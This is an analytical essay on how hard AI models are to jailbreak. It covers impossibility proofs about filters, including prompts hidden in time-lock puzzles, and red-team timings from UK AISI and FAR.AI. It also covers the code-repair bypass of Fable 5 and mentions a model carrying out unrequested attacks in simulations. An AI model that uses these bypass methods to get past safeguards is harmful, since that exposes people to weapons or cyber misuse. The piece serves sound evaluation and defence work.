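Computer security has a similar result. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an early researcher of computer viruses, proved that no program can identify every virus without ever making a mistake. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector labels it clean, and does nothing if the detector labels it a virus. Either label would be wrong, so the detector could not have been perfect.

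Antivirus companies could still do useful work because their customers meet only a tiny fraction of all possible programs. They recognised known viruses, watched for suspicious behaviour, and sent out updates when something new appeared. Some phones take the opposite approach and run only software from an approved store. This blocks a great many harmless programs, but a guard can be safe if people accept that loss.

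Cohen's proof was therefore a poor guide to whether antivirus software was worth buying, because it didn't establish how often detectors would fail or how much a virus writer would have to spend to beat them. But the precedent is only partly reassuring for AI developers. Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as an example of how hard it is to judge a program when its author is trying to hide what it does. And a missed computer virus is usually easier to recover from than a dangerous answer about a pathogen that gets past a model's safeguards.

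### Filters weaker than the model

Classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a developer has to run them on every request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can let jailbreaks past the classifier.

They use a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The solver has to do every squaring in order. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can use the repeating pattern this creates in the powers of 2 to reduce the task to working out 2⁴, which gives the same answer, 16. A real puzzle uses far more squarings and a number that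 nobody else can factor.

Suppose a harmful request is hidden in such a puzzle, and the puzzle is hidden in a prompt that looks harmless. A model with enough computing power can solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't even detect it. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could make these prompts about as quickly as ordinary users make innocent ones. So their theorem, unlike most of the others, addresses how much work an attack takes.

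The proof depends on time-lock puzzles being secure, which is widely believed but unproven. The more serious limitation is that it shows only that there are *some* models that no weaker filter can protect. Ball and colleagues construct one, which looks for hidden puzzles and carries out the instructions inside them, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof doesn't imply that Claude or GPT-5.6 would behave the same way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by suggesting that it holds for any system that relies on filters.

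Still, contrived weaknesses can sometimes be exploited in practice. Ball and colleagues mention a flaw in contracts on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers, inspired by the theorem, got past the filters on several commercial models with a much simpler version of the idea.

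Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check a model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of client. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. Plain instructions for a nerve agent are much easier to recognise than a subtly unfair business plan, so the theorem is less relevant to the misuse that developers fear most.

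They conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, so safety has to come partly from inside the model. Refusal training is inside the model. The activation classifiers that OpenAI uses with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra also count as inside it, because they monitor the model's own computations. A model that opens a puzzle has to represent the request somewhere in those computations. The theorem doesn't rule out a classifier noticing it there, but whether one would is an open question.

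Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) make two broader claims in *Jailbreak Paradox*, which they describe as a work in progress. The first is that for some models no near-perfect jailbreak classifier exists, and the second is that a weaker model can never detect all the jailbreaks of a stronger one. Neither of their short proofs seems to succeed.

The proof of the claim about classifiers starts with the most powerful model that anyone can jailbreak. If a perfect classifier existed for this model, adding it would produce a more powerful model, which supposedly contradicts the assumption that the original was the most powerful. But nobody could jailbreak the improved model, so the original can still be the most powerful *jailbreakable* model, and there is no contradiction. If "most powerful" instead means the most powerful model of any kind, the proof assumes from the start that this model can be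 jailbroken.

Rao and colleagues argue that a stronger model must be better than a weaker one at some task, and that the weaker model can't reliably judge prompts involving that task. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since a customs officer who couldn't make a drug may still recognise one. Rao and colleagues also define a stronger model as one that is at least as good at everything. A small classifier could be better than a large model at spotting jailbreaks, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

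One experiment tested three jailbreaks on three models, in a language that the weakest model barely understood. The strongest, GPT-4o, correctly judged all six replies from the other two models but only one of its own three, while the weakest judged none correctly. This suggests that a model has to understand a language to check replies written in it, but nine replies are too few to support much more than that.

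### Gödel's theorem and borderline prompts

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a proof that adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's discovery that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. A peer-reviewed journal published the paper in May 2026, and in June NIST announced that the proof showed there would always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules.

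The proof concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt. There are finitely many short programs and infinitely many harmful prompts, so most harmful prompts have no short program. But if the cutoff for "short" is above a certain length, no checker can prove that a particular prompt has no short program. If one could, a short program could search for such a proof and print that prompt, so the prompt would have a short program after all.

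That much is standard logic, but it doesn't follow, as Vassilev infers, that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrail. The checker can't prove a fact about program length, and a guardrail doesn't need that fact to block the prompt. For example, a rule that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, yet a simple program can enforce it perfectly without proving anything about program length. Amer and colleagues give an exact guard for rules of this kind. Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of the guardrails people actually want, but his proof doesn't establish it.

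His practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends constant red-teaming, frequent updates, and preparing to recover quickly, until finding a new jailbreak takes more resources than attackers have. This is very close to the argument that safeguards are useful because they make attacks slower and more expensive.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can't simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every result safe. Suppose that prompts have danger scores from 0 to 1, and that scores below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it treats similar prompts similarly, with no sudden jumps, it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe.

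The theorem guarantees failure only on a borderline prompt. Bhatt and colleagues show that some clearly unsafe prompts also survive, but only by assuming that danger rises steeply enough near the line. They had a computer check the whole proof, so an error in the mathematics is unlikely. But they stress that the theorem is narrow and doesn't apply to safety training, output filters, human review, or classifiers that simply reject a prompt. Rejection is excluded because it is a sudden jump. Most large developers use it, so the theorem is mainly a warning against relying on rewriting prompts alone.

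*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee and reports that it also works against attackers who adapt to it. Smoothing means giving a model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combining the results, so that an attack that depends on exact wording tends to fail. Guarantees of this type normally hold only for a limited range of attacks or up to a stated probability. They can be useful without contradicting the impossibility theorems, which concern perfect defence against every attack.

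### What the theorems add to the argument

The theorems strengthen step 4, though less than their titles suggest. If a developer wants a general-purpose model and forbids outputs based on their meaning, it can't promise perfect enforcement by inspecting text. The officials who told Anthropic to make Fable 5 impossible to jailbreak were asking for roughly this promise. Amer and colleagues suggest that such requirements instead specify a tolerated error rate for a particular use and kind of attacker, which would give developers a standard they could be held to.

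Most of the theorems don't establish how hard a jailbreak is to find, and we can infer very little about security from the mere existence of one. A thief who steals a bank card knows that one of the 10,000 four-digit PINs will work, but if the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, he has only a 0.03% chance of guessing it. Jailbreakers are better off than the thief because they can learn from their failures and from one another, so the analogy doesn't show that jailbreaks are hard to find. Wolf and colleagues do describe how to build a working prompt, but only for a model without other safeguards. Ball and colleagues prove that such prompts take little computation to make, but only for a specially constructed model.

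This gap also matters for Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's climbing argument, which works only if the risk of failure stays above some fixed minimum. Amer and colleagues' result on average error shows that undecidability doesn't guarantee such a minimum, so the argument still depends on the fallibility of people and equipment.

If anything, the theorems are a reason to reject step 2, which defines a safe model as one that nobody can get to help with harm. A standard that no useful general model can meet doesn't help anyone choose between Grok 4.5 and a model that costs over 200 times as much to break.

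### Ways round the theorems

Developers could also try to change the conditions the theorems assume. Su and colleagues assume that harmful knowledge remains in the model after safety training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests what happens if the model never learns it, by filtering material relevant to biological threats out of the data before training open-weight models. These models were much more resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing material than models with safeguards added at the end of training, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

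A jailbreak can make a model answer a question, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The model may give a confident but wrong answer, which is worse than no answer for someone working in a laboratory. Keeping knowledge out of a model also gives some protection when its weights are open, because users can remove refusal training but can't easily add what the model never learned. This approach is probably the best reply so far to the objection that safeguards disappear once people can download a model.

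The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had fetched it. A more capable model might also use general biology to work out some of what was filtered out. Filtering suits subjects that few people need, but it would work badly in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, as the Fable dispute showed.

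The proofs from undecidability no longer apply if prompts and answers have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many texts and somebody could in principle list the forbidden ones. In practice, there are far too many possible wordings, even of short texts, for anyone to do this. By Wolf and colleagues' estimates, a few sentences may also be enough to change a model's behaviour, so a limit tight enough to matter would make the model nearly useless for ordinary work. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a stricter option, in which the model can only receive or return texts from a pre-approved set. This prevents unexpected answers and suits the bank's chatbot, but not a general assistant.

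A developer can also restrict access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, because outsiders who can't send it prompts can't jailbreak it. The risk then comes from insiders, stolen accounts and stolen weights, which are familiar security problems with known partial remedies. But most people can't use a restricted model, so restricting access only postpones the problem for any developer that eventually wants to sell the model widely.

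A developer can restrict what an agent is able to do instead of who may talk to it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, with no false alarms, if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. Such a monitor can easily refuse a payment when a program attempts one, even though predicting from the program's text whether it will ever send money is undecidable. The refusal would work even if the agent had been jailbroken. The monitor can't help when every action looks ordinary and the harm lies in the content, as when an agent writes a weapon design to a file, so somebody still has to judge what the text means.

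## Whether jailbreaking is getting harder

To learn how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, somebody has to attack real models and record the effort, because proofs that jailbreaks exist don't establish this.

The best-known measurement comes from the Frontier AI Trends Report, which UK AISI published in December 2025. UK AISI's expert red-teamers tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. They jailbroke the first in 10 minutes, while the second took more than seven hours. UK AISI didn't name the models or say whether the same company made both.

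In both tests, success meant finding a universal jailbreak that made the model comply with a large share of the requests its developer had trained it to refuse. UK AISI says its jailbreaks typically extract information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. It also warns that compliance isn't the same as risk, because a novice might not be able to use the answers.

The testers broke the first model so quickly because they used a weakness that was already public. For the second, they had to invent a new jailbreak. Only the second model's time therefore includes the search for a weakness. The two times are good evidence that the second model's developer had fixed the known weaknesses. They are weaker evidence that new ones had become harder to find, since nobody reported how long it took to discover the weakness in the first model.

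Luck also affects how long testers take to find a jailbreak. If two models are equally hard to break, and testers have the same chance of success in every hour, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). For a fortyfold difference, that is about 2.4%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. However, UK AISI chose this pair to illustrate progress, and picking a striking pair from many tests makes a large ratio more likely.

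UK AISI credits the progress to extra safeguards that several companies had added, including new kinds of safety training, closer real-time monitoring of conversations, and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Its example of real-time monitoring is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Davies says his team worked with Anthropic on these classifiers, finding and reporting attacks that the two organisations then tried to fix. The classifiers seem to have made attackers work harder without stopping the best of them.

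### The cyber tests of 2026

UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, from helping with cyberattacks, and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier, weaker version. UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked, because the version OpenAI gave it was wrongly configured. Other outside testers had also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified.

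UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix the weaknesses it found. In every round, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours. Some of these kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them, and they didn't seem to make the model any worse at public tests of hacking skill. By the launch in July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

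The testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the monitor that decides what to block, and they could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker usually sees only that a request failed and has to guess why. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need longer, but nobody has reported how much longer. OpenAI could measure the difference by giving one team the same access as the testers and another team only the public product, then comparing their times.

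Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 with similar access for over a month. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. This is encouraging, but UK AISI's repeated success shows why a developer can't infer much from having fixed every known jailbreak. If new ones take only hours to find, the number known depends mostly on how long people have looked.

The seven hours from 2025 and the six hours from 2026 can't be compared directly, so they don't show that jailbreaking got slightly easier. The first figure is for biology and the second is for cybersecurity, where developers can't block as freely. A fair comparison would need an earlier cybersecurity test with the same access and the same standard of success. Even then, a difference as small as six hours against three would mean little, because if two models were equally hard to break, the second would still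 take at least twice as long as the first a third of the time.

### Searching by machine

Jailbreak searches can also be automated. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which would take one Nvidia A100 chip about 80 years.

This total is better evidence of how hard OpenAI searched than of what an attacker would have to spend on a jailbreak. It covers a large search using several methods, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of it went into finding the best jailbreak. UK AISI's testers found working jailbreaks within hours.

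Automation could also make attacks easier. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such techniques spread, a non-expert might be able to use a day of rented computing to break a safeguard that takes an expert a day to break. Measuring difficulty in expert hours would not capture that change.

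For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the figure is about 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this counts only the computing used by the model under attack, and only in one part of the search. OpenAI also says its automated attackers had become more efficient. The drop from 700,000 to 200,000 therefore doesn't mean OpenAI tested Astra less thoroughly, or that Astra was easier to break.

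The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI's testers had an advantage similar to UK AISI's, since they could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI added measures against the new jailbreaks and was still testing those measures when it published the card.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, so its safeguards matter more than those of earlier models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it strengthened the classifiers for GPT-5.6, then focused on the model itself for Astra.

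The results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts look dramatic. They show the percentage of attacks each model resisted with refusal training alone, without classifiers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
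| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

On the cyber prompts, 41% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8.5% against Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to succeed against Astra, instead of two or three. For severe biology prompts, the average would rise from about one attempt to 56.

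These comparisons favor the newer models because OpenAI generated the prompts with automated attackers that it had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. A newer model would probably score better on these prompts even if it were no harder to jailbreak in general. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models score so low because the prompts were designed to beat them. Astra's scores therefore don't show how it would do against prompts designed to beat Astra.

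Astra might also have learned only to recognise the attackers used in its training. OpenAI partly addressed this worry by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training data. It also tested Astra against attackers that respond to its answers and change their approach over a conversation. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. It again did better than earlier models, and this result is more convincing because real attackers also adapt. In a 2025 study, attackers who tailored their methods to each defence defeated most of the published academic defences they tried.

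SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, also tested the whole system, including the classifiers, on requests that it thought a model should refuse. Astra's safeguards stopped 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many got through. The share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. The test shows which requests the safeguards block, but it doesn't measure how long they would hold against somebody determined to get around them.

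Four private organisations also tried to jailbreak Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model capable enough to do the task. Unlike ordinary users, the testers got feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. This result looks better than those for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the testers spent on Astra.

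A report that no jailbreak was found needs to include the hours spent searching, because a failed search establishes only a minimum for the average time needed to find one. If the chance of success per hour is constant, 300 hours without a jailbreak would suggest that the average is at least 100 hours, since a lower average would give less than a 5% chance of such a long failure. Thirty hours without one would suggest only that the average is at least 10.

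OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had jailbroken both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. By late October 2026, the institute had published a post about Astra carrying out unrequested attacks in simulations, which is a different problem from jailbreaking, but none of its posts covered how hard it was to break the safeguards on Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An independent result for Astra would be particularly useful because the claim of a large improvement rests mostly on OpenAI's own tests.

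### Differences between providers and subjects

Models differ widely in how hard they are to jailbreak, which a single average would hide. Davies says that the latest models from some providers took his team about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours. FAR.AI's cost estimates for Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 differ even more. Its researchers also broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300.

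How hard a model is to jailbreak can vary just as much between subjects, as Davies's biology tests showed, because developers often build a classifier for one kind of misuse and rely on refusal training for the rest. UK AISI found that some models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a well-defended subject.

Cybersecurity shows why developers can't simply extend their strictest safeguards to everything. Security teams write small working exploits to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently they should fix it. Astra completed only 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks of this kind under its standard safeguards, but 92% with the looser settings that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. In this test, then, the standard safeguards mostly blocked work that OpenAI wants defenders to be able to do. GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 5% under standard safeguards, yet UK AISI still found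 universal jailbreaks in it, so a skilled attacker may still get through safeguards that block almost all ordinary requests of one kind.

### Whether smarter models resist better

Davies recalls that some people hoped models would start to understand what an attacker was doing, and refuse to help, once the models got a bit smarter.

UK AISI examined results from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. It compared how well each model resisted with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies says the more capable models tended to resist a little better, but the effect was small compared with the fortyfold difference in the biology tests.

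The result gives little reason to expect the next model to be safer just because it is smarter. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if its classifiers don't improve along with it. But intelligence could still help models resist jailbreaks. GPQA measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, and a model might be good at those without being good at recognising manipulation. The models also came from developers who had put very different amounts of work into safeguards, which could hide a benefit of capability.

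UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing defences. Astra fits this explanation. It is more capable and more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI credits the added robustness to new training techniques, not greater intelligence. If robustness depends on effort, it won't improve automatically. A developer can release a very capable model with poor safeguards, as the results for Grok 4.5 suggest, and a company that has made its models harder to break can stop making that effort if competitors release faster or users complain too much.

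### Open-weight models

In May 2026, FAR.AI reported that attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, 98 to 100% of the time. This was true in every field tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

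FAR.AI's researchers said that anyone with API access to DeepSeek's new model could use the old jailbreak, so nobody needed to download the weights or retrain anything. DeepSeek could have trained the model to resist an attack that was already public, so the result doesn't show that open weights make such failures unavoidable. OpenAI, for example, tests new models against old jailbreaks. When it ran previously reported cyber jailbreaks against Astra, none produced an exploit that counted as a success on its benchmark.

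Better refusal training would still leave the harder problem that users with the weights can undo that training. UK AISI's testers broke open-weight models about as quickly as they broke poorly defended closed ones. According to the summary published with Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. That ratio presumably depends on which closed model is used for comparison, since closed models differ so much.

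Some closed models share part of this weakness. Developers often let customers retrain a hosted model or use a version without some of the usual safeguards. UK AISI warns that both practices can create vulnerabilities that are hard to fix. A developer that reports how hard its chatbot is to break should therefore also test the model under both kinds of access.

The evidence for filtering dangerous material out of the training data has become more mixed. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a study of filtering in open-weight protein models, AI systems that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. The filtering was effective and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* had been more resistant to further training. The results may differ because the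 models were of different kinds, or because the researchers tried different amounts of retraining. Filtering seems to delay people who want to restore a dangerous ability, but nobody has established by how much.

### What an hour of expert work measures

Davies describes the time his team needs to break a model as a "pretty rough metric". It is easy to understand and, unlike most test scores, covers the whole system, but it has several weaknesses.

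The time it takes to find a jailbreak depends partly on chance. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a single jailbreak found after six hours is compatible with an average time of anywhere from about 1.6 to about 240 hours. Testers can narrow that range by having several teams attack the same model separately, but published times are usually for a single successful attack.

The testers also change. Davies's team had been breaking models for two years and kept developing better attacks as defences improved. If a developer makes its safeguards twice as hard to break while the testers become twice as fast, breaking the model takes the same number of hours, even though anyone who hasn't kept up with the testers would find it harder than before. Conversely, if a new group of testers takes longer than an experienced one, the model may look more secure than it is.

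The time an expert needs to develop a jailbreak is a poor guide to how long other people would need. UK AISI expected that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop one like the one its testers invented. But a novice can also copy a jailbreak, so most attackers' success depends mainly on whether anyone has published one that the developer hasn't blocked.

Developers could report how long a newly published jailbreak keeps working and how much somebody has to change it after a fix. FAR.AI's dollar estimates are another improvement, because its researchers used the same toolkit on every model, which makes the models easier to compare. But a fixed toolkit will gradually become a poor guide to what attackers can do as they invent new methods. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks, which would at least help testers agree on what they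 have found.

Jailbreaks also become more useful to attackers as models become more capable. In a simulated attack on a company's network, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 32 steps in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. If both models take about six hours to jailbreak, an attacker gains considerably more by jailbreaking the newer one. Safeguards therefore have to become harder to break just to keep the effort needed for a successful attack from falling.

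### Whether there is a trend

There is fairly good evidence that the most careful developers have got better at blocking attacks they know about. UK AISI's ten-minute jailbreak used a publicly known weakness, while the later model required a new one. OpenAI's tests of old jailbreaks on Astra also support this, although OpenAI ran them itself. Blocking known attacks hinders people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, who far outnumber those who can invent them.

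The evidence that *new* jailbreaks are getting harder to find is much weaker. Experts needed about seven hours to find one for a well-defended model on biology in 2025, six hours for GPT-5.5 on cyberattacks, and often only hours for GPT-5.6. These figures don't establish a trend, because the subject and the testers' access and experience all varied. Astra may be the first clear improvement, if outside testers confirm what OpenAI reports.

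The market as a whole shows no clear trend. As late as September 2026, FAR.AI jailbroke Qoder, an AI coding tool, on 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests. Making Claude or GPT harder to jailbreak doesn't stop an attacker who can switch to a weaker model that can still do the task.

A fairly simple test could settle whether jailbreaking is getting harder. The same team would attack an old model and a new one in the same month, with the same access, the same requests and a fixed budget. People who had never jailbroken a model would then do the same. If the new model took longer to jailbreak in both cases, safeguards would have improved, regardless of what attackers had learned between the two releases. UK AISI has the testers and access to run this test on closed models, if developers keep older models available with their original safeguards.

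## Whether a jailbreak leads to harm

Even an easy jailbreak does no extra harm if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Measuring what a jailbreak adds requires comparing the jailbroken model with the attacker's other options.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, turns this idea of marginal risk into a test for claims that an open-weight model is dangerous. Under this test, anyone making such a claim should describe the threat, estimate how large it would be without the model, and account for existing defences. They should then give evidence that the model adds to the threat, consider how hard the addition would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse left out several of these steps.

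The same test works for jailbreaks, but the answer depends on what one compares the jailbroken model with. Suppose a novice would succeed at some attack 2% of the time with a search engine, 9% with the best open-weight model, and 10% with a jailbroken leading model. The jailbroken model adds eight percentage points over the search engine but only one over the open-weight model. A developer deciding how urgently to fix the jailbreak needs the one-point figure, while a government assessing how much AI has raised the risk needs the eight-point figure. If every developer used only the smaller figure, each could truthfully say its own model added almost nothing, even though together they had made the attack five times as likely to succeed.

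### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The best-documented dispute about marginal risk concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 together with the less restricted Mythos 5. Testers had found no universal jailbreak before launch, but within about 48 hours of the release Pliny claimed to have broken Fable. In a two-sentence post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) treated the claim as settled but did not mention what the bypass produced.

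Researchers at Amazon also found a way past the safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with US officials. He reportedly raised it as part of a wider concern about leading models, not as a complaint about Anthropic in particular.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

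On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier.

### What the bypass produced

Before the order, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to review the Amazon report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

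By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They got Fable to repair the code, then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all find the flaws described in the report. All eight models tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. An attacker who wanted these results could therefore have downloaded Kimi instead of using Fable. If Anthropic's tests are right, what Amazon obtained added almost no risk.

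Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the outside support for it is weaker than it looks. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making much the same argument, but Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the report. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted it knew little about the specifics. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only Anthropic's account of that finding.

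Because the flaws were already known or deliberately planted, the report couldn't establish whether the same technique would get Fable to find flaws that weaker models miss. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the technique to look for flaws too. He adds that the technique didn't unlock the underlying model's most dangerous ability, finding several flaws and combining them into a complete attack. A better test would have used flaws that Kimi and GPT-5.5 couldn't find, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.

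### The government's reasons

The government gave few public reasons for its order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order contained no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

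That reasoning is about whether Fable can be broken, not what an adversary would gain by breaking it. It makes more sense if officials saw the Amazon finding as a warning. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks UK AISI uses to test hacking ability. A later bypass that unlocked that full ability in Fable could matter a great deal, even if Amazon's didn't.

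How much a jailbreak of Fable would matter depends on whether attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere, and Fable's defenders disagree about that. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, while the open letter's signatories wrote that models of this class are "not uniquely good at these tasks". If the signatories are right, even a universal jailbreak of Fable would add little to what attackers already have. But if Anthropic is right, the safeguards block a capability that attackers can't get elsewhere, and the case for releasing Fable depends on how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

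Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have contributed to the controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether the controls were based on objective security concerns. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

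The end of the controls doesn't settle who was right about the jailbreak. By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier and promised the government earlier access to its models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The technical fix, the new commitments, or both could have satisfied officials.

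### What the fix cost users

Anthropic hasn't said how many additional harmless coding and debugging requests the new classifier blocks. Users had complained about Fable's caution even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The signatories of the open letter wrote that Fable's safeguards had been a joke among security professionals on launch day.

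Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. So an attacker may get equivalent help from the fallback model, at least with flaws as simple as those in the Amazon report. The classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it would have.

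Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hurt defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the fix had done so, because their daily work is routine coding and debugging. She added that many of the organisations that most need help will never qualify for Mythos. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and add heavily to computing costs.

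Anthropic's own rules partly support her. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable's classifiers are meant to block, which classes repairing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use they should allow. The company calls any blocks on such repairs false positives that result from its safety margin. The new classifier seems to have made more of these errors to stop a technique that Anthropic itself considered routine defensive work. That may have been a reasonable trade-off for getting the model back, but it is hard to justify by the marginal risk of the Amazon finding alone.

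Users also gave up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledges that this policy has hurt it with customers.

### Minor, narrow and universal

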